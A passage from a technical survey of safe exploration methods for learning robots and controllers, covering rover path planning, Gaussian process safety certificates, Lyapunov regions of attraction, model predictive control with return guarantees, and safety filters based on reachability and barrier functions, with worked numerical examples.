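The published algorithm weakens the guarantee by setting "home" to the rover's current location each time it plans. The required probability therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole mission, so the risk of getting stranded can build up from plan to plan.

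For the Mars test, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated 15,000 steps on real terrain data covering a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into 20-metre squares. They scored exploration by how much it reduced the height map's entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
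| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a requirement, the rover promptly got stuck in a crater. It did as badly with a 98% requirement calculated on the averaged map without penalties. The table gives only one result per level, so although 70% looks attractive there, we can't tell how often a rover with that requirement would be lost.

### Three tests for every new state

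Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapt SafeOpt to a learner that has to travel between measurements. They assume that the learner knows where every action leads and that an action always has the same effect. The unknown quantity is each state's safety margin $f(s)$, which must be at least 0. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe set only if it passes three tests:

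1. The learner can certify the state's margin from another state $s'$ in the safe set, because $\ell_t(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge 0$. This is SafeOpt's test, with $d(s, s')$ as the distance between the two states.
2. A single action leads to the state from the safe set.
3. A route leads from the state back to the safe set and passes only through states with certified margins.

If $S_t$ contains the states with certified margins and $\hat S_t$ those that pass all three tests, then

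$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1}).$$

$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})$ contains the previous safe set and every state reachable from it in one action. To compute $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$, the learner starts with the previous safe set, adds every certified state from which some action leads into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing.

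In a small example, a rover drives on six squares, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. An accurate height map shows which moves are possible. The rover can drive down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. It doesn't know how firm the ground is, and it sinks where the margin for firmness is negative. The margin changes by at most 0.4 between neighboring squares in a row or column, and the rover knows at the start that A and B are firm.

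| Square | Height | Possible moves | What certifies the ground | When it joins the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B, D | Known at the start | At the start |
| B | 2 | A, C, E | Known at the start | At the start |
| C | 0 | None | Reading at B | Never |
| D | 1 | A, E | Reading at A | After the reading at A |
| E | 0 | D | Reading at B | After the reading at A |
| F | 2 | C, E | Reading at E | Never |

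Suppose the rover measures B first and gets a lower bound of 0.5. This certifies the ground one square away, at C and E, but not two squares away, at D. SafeOpt would now allow trials at C and E. SafeMDP would allow neither, because C is a pit with firm ground but no exit, and the only way out of E leads through D, where the rover might sink.

The rover then measures A and again gets a lower bound of 0.5. This certifies D, which joins the safe set because the rover can drive there from A and back. E, previously a possible trap, joins at the same time because the whole route from E through D to A is now certified. No amount of data about the ground can make C a safe destination.

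If a reading at E later gives a lower bound of at least 0.4, it certifies the ground at F. F still fails the second test, because it's two levels above both of its neighbours. The measurement may be wasted, since SafeMDP chooses readings that would certify new margins without checking whether the learner could ever reach those states.

### What SafeMDP guarantees

The theorem for SafeMDP makes the same assumptions about smoothness and noise as SafeOpt's. It also requires that the learner can travel between any two states of the initial safe set without leaving it. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every state along every route is safe, and after finitely many readings the learner has found everything it could safely reach and return from, up to the chosen accuracy. The theorem limits the number of readings but not the distance travelled. SafeMDP always goes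 to the most uncertain useful state, so it may travel back and forth across the whole safe region.

SafeMDP needs much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method because it separates the unknown margins from the known moves, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program at every step. It can also define safety by sets of states, because its actions always have the same effect and repeating one adds no risk. Moldovan and Abbeel show that sets of states are not enough when moves are random. In their example, the same action from the same state belongs to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the risk grows with each repetition.

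Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could enter safely but not leave safely. The heights were unknown, so the rover had to learn whether each move was too steep. The researchers therefore gave each move its own safety margin by inserting an extra state between the two squares it connected. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25.

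In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target. With the return test but no slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. With both tests but no preference for readings likely to enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

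The experiment is good evidence for combining the tests, but not for the theorem. The theorem uses the very large confidence factor from Srinivas and colleagues. Turchetta and colleagues replaced it with a constant that, by the formula in their paper, gives error bars of only 1.4 standard deviations on either side. They also had to tune the kernel so that the rover would stay safe and still explore, and nobody could do that tuning safely on an unknown planet.

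### When the learner doesn't know where its actions lead

An engineer can test a rover on Earth, but not on every soil it will meet. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assume that similar actions from similar states have similar results, with known Lipschitz constants, instead of assuming that the learner knows where untried actions lead.

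Suppose a robot has tried an action once and observed where it ended up. If the Lipschitz constant for states is 1, the same action from a state 0.5 away must end inside a circle of radius 0.5 around that place. Every other move the robot has tried gives another circle, and the true outcome lies where all the circles overlap. If the robot has a safe way back from everywhere in the overlap, it can take the action. The robot prioritizes actions that would reduce its uncertainty most per step, counting the steps needed to get to where it can try them.

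This guarantee holds with certainty if the constants are correct and an action from a given state always has the same result. Bıyık and colleagues tested the method only in simulated navigation. They define a safe state purely as one from which the robot can return to the initial safe set, so a separate limit on temperature or slope would need its own certificate.

### Cheaper calculations on board

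As readings accumulate, exact Gaussian process regression can become too slow for a rover's limited computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Each square stores a few running totals, and a new reading changes only the totals of squares within a fixed distance $\lambda$. An update therefore takes the same amount of computation however many readings the rover has taken, although the rover still has to recompute the safe set and plan its route.

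Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the three tests and the assumption of known, predictable moves. It needs a correct Lipschitz constant but no RKHS norm. If all $N$ nearby readings have equal weight, the error in a square's estimate is at most

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma}{N}\sqrt{2(1+N)\ln\left(\frac{2n\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n$ is the number of squares. The first term allows for differences between neighbouring squares, and the second for noise. With the settings from their Mars simulation and 1,600 squares, the bound is 0.35 after one nearby reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More data can't bring it below 0.08, because the average always mixes in neighbouring squares.

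In that simulation, CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian process method. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states for their method and 674 for SNO-MDP. The first figure is hard to accept because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, and they say a sixth of those are unsafe. They also used the same Lipschitz constant as on an artificial grid, without reporting whether it was correct for the Martian terrain.

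The new method needs less computation but more readings. This is worthwhile if the rover takes readings as it drives and its processor is the bottleneck. If each reading requires a slow drive or uses scarce power, ten seconds of computing may be the better option.

### Random moves

On sand or ice, a rover may slip into a different square from the one it aimed for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the arrival and return tests to random moves with known probabilities.

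For the return test, the learner looks for states with an action that has some chance of bringing it closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states with certified margins. It then removes any state from which a slip could lead to a state without such an action, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. From the remaining states, the learner can keep trying to return without risk. Because there are finitely many states, it will eventually get back with probability 1, though nobody can predict how many attempts it will need.

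A move passes the arrival test only if every possible result is acceptable, not just the intended one. In the six-square example, suppose driving from B to E has a 5% chance of ending in the pit at C. The rover is no longer allowed to make that move, but it can still reach E through A and D if the moves along that route carry no such risk.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials on eight maps, where moves went as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped to a neighbouring diagonal. Their learner reached the goal in every trial without breaking the safety limit. GoOSE, the goal-directed method described earlier, assumes predictable moves, and it broke the limit in 65% of trials even with an added check of the next intended state. The gap shows how much slipping matters, though few real robots slip this often.

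The return guarantee applies only when the number of states is finite. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues drop it and check only that the likely results of the next move are safe. In 425 simulated runs per method, their method had a violation rate of 6.8%, compared with 49.8% for the version of GoOSE they tested. That is still far too high for a machine that can't survive a single violation. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process. A variant that narrowed its error bars whenever it got stuck reached the goal in 88% of runs, up from 70%, but its violation rate rose to 9.9%.

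Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to push past crisp cans to the other side of a table without tipping any of them too far. The cans looked alike, but rocks and foam inside gave them different weights and balance. The arm succeeded in an easy and a hard arrangement, while a controller that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. They don't report how many times they ran each arrangement. The arm used the version without a return guarantee, so the test shows that the method can avoid immediate harm on hardware but not that it can avoid traps.

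## Certifying whole trajectories when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the rover methods assume the learner knows where each move leads, or at least how likely each result is. A drone has a continuous range of positions, speeds and angles, and its engineers may have only a rough model of how it responds to its propellers, so the learner has to discover the dynamics by experiment. It also has to certify the whole path that follows from an action, because a drone that is still clear of a wall may already be flying too fast to stop in time.

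Methods for this problem often write the dynamics as a known part plus an unknown part:

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action, $h$ is the engineer's model and $g$ is the error in that model. After each step, the learner compares the state $h$ predicted with the observed state, and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. If the assumptions about noise and the RKHS norm hold, the error of every one-step prediction is within the usual bound $\beta\sigma$.

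### How a one-step error grows

Suppose each one-step prediction is wrong by at most $e$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the current policy, so that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $L\,d$ apart one step later. After two steps, the first error has grown to at most $L\,e$ and the second step has added another $e$. After $k$ steps, the prediction can be wrong by

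$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

The table shows this limit for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

The error levels off if $L$ is below 1. If $L$ is above 1, the error grows exponentially, so a model that is accurate one step ahead may be useless twenty steps ahead.

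A model that underestimates friction is wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors don't cancel. Treating them as independent would make the forecast look better than it is. With $L = 1$, twenty independent errors of typical size 0.01 add up to only about 0.045, because many of them cancel.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) encloses all the states the system might reach at each step in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, without assuming independence. The computer passes the current ellipsoid through a linearised version of $h$, which gives another ellipsoid. It then enlarges this ellipsoid to allow for the Gaussian process's error bound, the curvature that the linearisation ignores, and the variation of $g$ across the current ellipsoid. Repeating this gives one ellipsoid per step, and with probability at least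 $1-\delta$ every true state lies in its step's ellipsoid. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits, the trajectory is safe with at least that probability.

If the plan is a fixed list of actions, it makes no corrections along the way, and the ellipsoids quickly become too large. Koller and colleagues therefore plan a feedback rule for each step, which adds a correction proportional to the state's distance from the ellipsoid's centre. If a deviation would grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and the correction removes 0.4 times the deviation, the factor drops to 0.8, which moves the forecast from the last column of the table to the first. The corrections use part of the motor's range, so the planner must also check that every action the rule might produce is within the motor's limits.

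### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function makes long forecasts unnecessary. It assigns each state a number $v(x)$, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If $v$ falls at every step, the system settles at the target, much as a marble that keeps losing energy settles at the bottom of a bowl. In mechanical systems, total energy is often a good candidate for $v$.

A policy's region of attraction is a set of states that the system never leaves under that policy and from which it eventually reaches the target. To certify such a region, an engineer chooses a level $c$ and checks that $v$ falls in one step from every state with $v(x) \le c$ except the target. The system can't leave this region, because $v$ would have to rise above $c$, so the same check applies after every step. The certificate therefore covers any number of steps but needs only one-step predictions.

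*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies this check to a learned model. The learner can't check infinitely many states, so it checks the points of a grid. At each point, it uses the Gaussian process to compute the highest value that $v$ could plausibly have after one step, and requires that value to be below the current $v$ by more than $L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $L_{\Delta v}$ limits how fast the one-step change in $v$ can vary from state to state.

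Consider a system with a single state $x$, a target of 0, and $v(x) = |x|$. Under the current policy, $x$ becomes $0.5x + 0.5x^3$ at the next step. The true region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. For example, 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, while 1.1 grows to 1.22. Suppose $L_{\Delta v}$ is 3 and $\tau$ is 0.01, so $v$ must fall by more than $L_{\Delta v}\tau = 0.03$ for a state to pass. At 0.8, the model predicts 0.656 with an error of at most 0.08. The next state is therefore at most 0.736, a fall of at least 0.064, and 0.8 passes. At 0.9, the model predicts 0.815 with an error of at most 0.15, so $x$ could rise to 0.965 and the state fails.

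To certify more states, the learner needs data. From a state in the certified region, it may try any action whose worst-case result also lies inside the region. The value of $v$ is allowed to rise during such an experiment because the policy can bring the system back afterwards. The learner chooses the permitted experiment with the most uncertain result, refits the model, adjusts the policy to make the certified region as large as possible, and repeats. In the example, if readings near 0.8 cut the possible error at 0.9 to 0.05, the worst case there becomes 0.865, so 0.9 passes too. If a new policy shrinks the certified region, the learner can go back to the old one.

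Very close to the target, $v$ is too small to fall by a fixed margin, so the method needs an initial policy already known to stabilise the system in a small region around the target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true region and no experiment takes the system out of the true region. After finitely many readings, the learner has also explored at least as much as an idealised learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the one-step results there to a chosen accuracy. The exploration guarantee requires finding the best policy exactly, which is intractable, so the version they ran keeps only the safety guarantee.

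They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base must balance upright. The motor is too weak to bring the rod back up once it tilts past a certain angle. The engineer's model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only near the upright position. After 50 readings, a neural network policy performed much better and had a larger certified region, which lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell. However, they fixed the confidence factor at 2 and acknowledge that the certificate then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for the whole region at once.

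The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 values per variable, a drone with six state variables would require a trillion grid points. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the computation doesn't have to finish in real time, because the system can keep running under the last certified policy. The selection rule also assumes that the learner can get to any state in the certified region to run an experiment. A simulation can start in any state, but a physical pendulum has to swing there first, and it may be unable to reach some combinations of angle and speed.

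A larger region allows more informative experiments, which improve the model and may enlarge the region again. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this process as ending in an equilibrium, where the model supports no larger region and data from the region would not improve the model. In one simulated task, the region grew until it reached equilibrium after eight iterations.

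### Plans that end where a known controller is safe

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. It examines only trajectories that start from the current state, so it doesn't need a grid over all states. But a plan that is safe for ten steps may still end in a state where every available action is unsafe.

Koller and colleagues prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a self-driving car, the region might be slow driving in the middle of the lane, where a simple steering controller can keep the car. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, accepts a plan only if all its ellipsoids lie within the state limits, all its possible actions lie within the motor's limits, and the final ellipsoid lies entirely inside the safe region.

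Suppose the car has a four-step plan to move out, look past a lorry, move back and slow down. It carries out the first step and then finds no new plan it can certify. It can still follow the last three steps of the old plan, which end in the safe region, where the steering controller takes over. The car therefore stays safe whether the planner failed because no new safe plan exists or because it ran out of time.

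The safety proof assumes that the model's error bounds hold everywhere, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. It then shows by induction that at every time step the learner has a sequence of feedback rules that keeps the system within its limits until it reaches the safe region.

The claim is true at the start because the system begins in the safe region and the known controller keeps it there. Suppose it is true at time $t$, and the learner applies the first rule in its sequence. If the learner finds a new certified plan at time $t+1$, that plan satisfies the claim. If not, the learner keeps the rest of the old sequence and appends the known controller. The system is inside the ellipsoid that the old plan predicted for time $t+1$, so the remaining ellipsoids still contain its future path, which stays within the limits and ends in the safe region. The claim is therefore true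 at time $t+1$ and, by induction, at every later time.

The error bounds hold for all states and actions at once, so the failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire experiment, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's rover algorithm bounds the failure probability of each plan separately.

SafeMPC explores by choosing plans that pass through states where the model is uncertain. In tests on a simulated pendulum, the learner started with 25 readings from the safe region and planned between one and five steps ahead. With one step, it could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps gave the best results. With five, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, so the learner had to be more cautious. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the plans as the model improves.

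The learner also did better, except with one-step plans, when it made two plans at once. One was a certified return to safety, and the other was a five-step exploration plan based on an uncertified forecast that took less computation. The two plans had to share their first action. Since the certified plan guaranteed a way back after that action, the exploration plan could be wrong without putting the pendulum at risk.

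These tests used a confidence factor of 2. The team also derived the safe region from the pendulum's true dynamics, which an engineer wouldn't know. On a real machine, somebody has to find a region and a controller that work despite the model's errors, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in general. Their equation for the dynamics has no term for outside disturbances, so the proof doesn't cover a gust of wind.

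### Guaranteeing that the learner explores enough

SafeMPC's proof does not guarantee that the learner explores, since it would also hold for a learner that never left the safe region. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) add a guarantee that the learner explores enough in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. They consider a robot that knows its dynamics but not where the obstacles are, and can measure its safety margin at its current position.

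Their rule is to visit any state where the interval for the margin is at least $\epsilon$ wide, provided that the robot has a certified path there and back to a safe set. If no such state exists, exploration is over. The limit on information gain ensures that it ends. With $\lambda$ as the noise variance, the number of readings $n$ satisfies

$$n\,\epsilon^2 \le \frac{8}{\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)}\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n.$$

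Unlike the limit for SafeOpt, this one doesn't grow with the number of candidate settings. The values that gave about a million trials in the SafeOpt example give about 62,000 here. That is still too many for most experiments, but the limit applies even to a robot moving through continuous space. The robot can also travel to any sufficiently uncertain place each time, not just the most uncertain one. Each round trip has a maximum duration, so the total exploration time is limited too.

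No method can safely explore the whole of some systems. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its circle. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to detect it, and by then it can't turn back. They therefore assume that the system can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the certified region and still return, which is true of many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

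Their main algorithm, SageMPC, saves time by replanning as soon as it has a new reading. It always has a certified way back but rarely uses it. If it has a destination, it explores only as far as it needs to, like GoOSE. In simulations of a wheeled robot, the team ran each variant 40 times on a mapping task and 40 times on a navigation task, in ten random environments per task. All variants completed both tasks safely, and replanning made them faster. The tests favoured the method because the researchers drew the obstacles from the same kind of Gaussian process that the robot assumed. The robot's error bars extended only about 1.7 standard deviations on either side, much less than the proof requires.

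*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* requires exact knowledge of the dynamics, a requirement that later work relaxes. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts with a linear model that a controller can stabilise and learns the nonlinear remainder during operation. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the exploration guarantee to unknown dynamics.

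If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. The 2025 method therefore looks for a policy that is safe under every plausible version of the dynamics and would reach a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one of them. The learner then runs this policy. If the system stays near the predicted path, the learner gets a measurement close to the uncertain state. If the system strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner has collected data there.

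For this argument to work, the learner has to aim for states that are more uncertain than the readings it needs. To be sure of a reading where the uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_c$, it must plan to reach a state where the uncertainty is at least

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L + L_w)^k.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible disturbance, and $L_w$ limits how fast the uncertainty can change between states. Exploration ends when the learner can find no state with an uncertainty as high as $\epsilon_d$. With $\epsilon_c = 0.01$, $L_w = 0.1$, 20 steps and no disturbance, $\epsilon_d$ is 0.067 if $L = 1$ and 0.64 if $L = 1.2$. If $L$ is above 1, long plans therefore leave the model imprecise unless the engineer chooses a much smaller $\epsilon_c$, which requires many more readings.

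Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system is safe at all times and exploration ends after a bounded number of plans. By then, the learner can certify every policy that is truly safe by some margin, as long as a continuous path of safe policies connects that policy to one already certified. The learner does not need to reset the system between experiments. The margin can't be arbitrarily small, because it grows with the size of the disturbances.

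A practical version, SageDynX, learns only what the task requires. It compares the best reward that any plausible dynamics would allow with the reward its best certified policy is guaranteed to earn, and stops exploring when the two are close. The experiments simulated a drone tracking a heart-shaped path and a car following a racing line, with ten random seeds each. They compared SageDynX with two other controllers, one that did not learn and one that explored before pursuing the task. SageDynX's total shortfall from a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of theirs. Each new plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough for real-time control.

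To achieve this speed, SageDynX checks its plans against a finite sample of plausible dynamics, so its safety also depends on the sample being large enough. The proof requires a set of states in which the learner can steer the system from any state to any other under all plausible dynamics. To guarantee near-optimal reward, it also assumes that the learner already has an accurate model inside that set. Prajapat and colleagues note that planning for the largest possible disturbance may be too cautious, and that their reward guarantee covers only a finite number of steps.

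*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves similar results for a neural network. During exploration, the learner adjusts only the output layer, whose predictions are weighted sums of the network's internal state. This makes an error bound possible, but the proof assumes that some choice of weights describes the true system.

### A ball of safe actions for linear systems

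The calculations are simpler if the dynamics are linear, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$ plus noise, and the learner only has to find $A$ and $B$. Even then, checking one step at a time isn't enough, because a state that is safe now can make later damage unavoidable, as in the gas turbine. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* therefore certifies whole sequences of actions.

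The method starts from a nominal action that is safe to keep applying, such as running the cooling fans of a data centre at high speed. The learner looks for the largest ball of actions around the nominal one such that any sequence of actions from the ball keeps the system within its limits under every plausible $A$ and $B$. It can then use any actions from the ball, even random ones, without further checks. As the data improve the model, the ball grows, and the learner can construct new balls around actions on its surface.

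Google researchers proposed this method and tested it on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables and two controls, fan speed and water flow. The ball shrank to the nominal action alone when the model's relative error exceeded about 2%. A learner can't reach that accuracy by running only the nominal action, because data from a constant fan speed don't show the effect of changing it. The first model therefore has to come from other data, such as past operating records.

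After 20,000 readings, a learner with up to 14 balls had an actual model error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0075 for a learner with one. Collecting that many readings from one unit would take about a week, although a data centre could spread the work over many units. The safety check in these tests was weaker than a proof because it used only the expected temperatures, without the noise, and searched for the worst case with an approximate method that can miss it. A ball that passes may therefore still contain an unsafe sequence.

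### Systems whose runs differ by chance

Wind can push a drone along a different path each time it repeats the same manoeuvre. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method that learns the probability distribution of the paths instead of a single path. The method fits three models to data from repeated runs of each control sequence. The first predicts where the system is likely to be at each moment, the second predicts the probability that it is in the safe region, and the third predicts the probability that it ends the run where an operator can reset it.

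The learner starts with at least one control sequence that is known to be safe and to allow a reset. At each iteration, it runs the sequence it is most uncertain about, choosing only from those whose lower bounds on the probabilities of safety and reset are high enough. It stops when the uncertainty is below a chosen threshold for every permitted sequence. The proof assumes that the distributions vary smoothly with the controls and that the learner knows bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset functions.

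The safety guarantee applies to each moment separately, so if the required probability of being safe is 90%, far more than 10% of runs may leave the safe region at some point.

For a sufficiently smooth system, the proof also requires the number of repetitions of each control sequence to grow at least with the cube of the number of iterations. Ignoring constants, 100 iterations would require a million repetitions of each sequence, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a drone.

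Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional simulation, where 1,000 iterations took less than 32 minutes. With required probabilities of 90%, the learner explored only a small part of the possible control sequences. Its predictions of safety across all sequences had a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 for a learner without safety requirements. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.70 means that most of the predictions were badly wrong. The learned model is therefore useful only for sequences that the learner has certified. The team leaves tests on physical systems to future work.

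## Supervisors that override unsafe actions

SafeMPC and SageDynX each use one planner both to choose experiments and to keep them safe. Most reinforcement learning algorithms have no such planner, but a separate safety filter can keep their actions safe. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the filter passes it to the machine, alters it or replaces it. The safety proof covers the filter and the machine but not the learner, so an engineer can swap one learning algorithm for another without redoing the proof. It applies equally whether the actions come from an untrained neural network or a human operator. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, describes a filter for motor racing that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible.

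### How early a cart has to brake

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most $a$. Under full braking, it travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At 4 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 1.6 m, so a filter that intervenes only when the cart is 1 m from the wall can't prevent the crash.

The filter also needs a margin for model error. Suppose a slope or a slippery floor can change the cart's acceleration by up to $e = 1.5$ m/s² in either direction. The brakes then guarantee a deceleration of only 3.5 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes

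$$\frac{v^2}{2(a-e)} = 2.29 \text{ m}.$$

The margin is 0.69 m at this speed and four times as large at 8 m/s, so a fixed margin would be too small for a fast cart or needlessly large for a slow one. The guarantee depends entirely on $e$. If the floor allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², a cart that starts braking 2.29 m from the wall hits it at 1.5 m/s.

### Reachability: computing the safe states in advance

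Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the system can stay safe. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance that always pushes in the worst direction. Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the wall. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin from then on if both sides play perfectly. For a cart moving towards the wall from a distance $z$, $V = z - v^2/(2(a-e))$, which is how far from the wall it would stop in the worst case.

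Few systems have such a simple formula, so a computer calculates $V$ on a grid of states. In a version with discrete time steps, it starts with $V = l$ everywhere and repeatedly applies

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\left\{l(x),\ \max_u \min_d V(x')\right\},$$

where $u$ is the action, $d$ is the disturbance and $x'$ is the next state. When the values stop changing, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest set that the controller can keep safe against the assumed disturbances. The filter then only has to look up $V$. While $V$ is positive the learner may do anything, and when $V$ reaches zero the filter applies the action that raises it most.

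The main obstacle is computing $V$ on a grid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of this calculation at six continuous state variables. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$, but the guarantee no longer holds if the approximation is wrong.

The other weakness is the assumed disturbance bound. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) checks this assumption against data while the system runs. It fits a Gaussian process to the difference between predicted and measured accelerations, takes the 95% interval at each state as the disturbance bound, and recomputes the safe set from time to time. Because the 95% applies to each state separately, the bound is weaker than one that holds at all states at once.

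They also prove that the disturbance bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. If it is correct in every state from which the cart would stop 1 m short of the wall ($V = 1$), full braking in those states keeps $V$ at 1 or more, and a slippery patch in the last metre can't cause a crash. But the filter has to intervene at $V = 1$ instead of waiting for $V = 0$, which requires some sign that the model is unreliable closer to the wall.

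Calculating the probability that such a reliable boundary exists was too slow for the drone, so the experiments used a simpler check. The computer uses the latest readings to estimate the probability that the disturbance at the current state is within the bound. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over. The check guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, $V$ doesn't fall at that moment.

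Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors learning to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A separate controller kept the drone level, which left two state variables, height and vertical speed. In the first test, the learner started in mid-air with all its gains at zero, so the drone fell. The filter applied full thrust when the drone was just above the floor. After about 40 seconds of frequent interventions, the learner managed to climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target heights, without having crashed.

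In the second test, the drone recomputed its safe set after 10 seconds of flight, but the new set was too permissive because it was based on so little data. The drone then measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the check repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A later model that used 20 seconds of data gave a smaller safe set, and the check did not intervene again.

In the third test, a fan on the floor, which the model did not include, blew at the drone. Without the check, the drone hit the ground several times, even though its filter used a computed safe set. With the check, it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow. The researchers show only one flight of each kind, but the crashes demonstrate that a reachability certificate can fail on a real machine when conditions change.

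### Barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if $h$ does not shrink too fast:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the system can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step, so $h$ never becomes negative. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

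$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}.$$

The solution is the allowed action nearest to the proposal. In continuous time, the inequality becomes $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ for some positive rate $\alpha$. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the nearest allowed action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

For the cart, $h = z - v^2/2(a-e)$ is a valid barrier function. With the worst disturbance, the inequality limits the commanded acceleration towards the wall to

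$$u \le -a + \alpha\,(a-e)\,\frac{h}{v}.$$

At 4 m/s with $\alpha = 1$ per second, the cart may coast but not accelerate when it is 8 m from the wall, and at 4 m it must brake at 3.5 m/s². A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention. With $\alpha = 4$, the cart could still accelerate at 1 m/s² at that distance.

The filter is easy to run once $h$ is known, but finding $h$ can be difficult. The distance to the wall alone isn't a valid choice, because no available braking force can satisfy the inequality when the cart is 0.1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. The simpler function $h = z - 1.8v$ is valid for the cart at speeds up to 6.3 m/s, but it reserves 7.2 m at 4 m/s, about three times as much as necessary. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that a barrier function generally covers only part of the largest safe set and is hard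 to construct for nonlinear systems.

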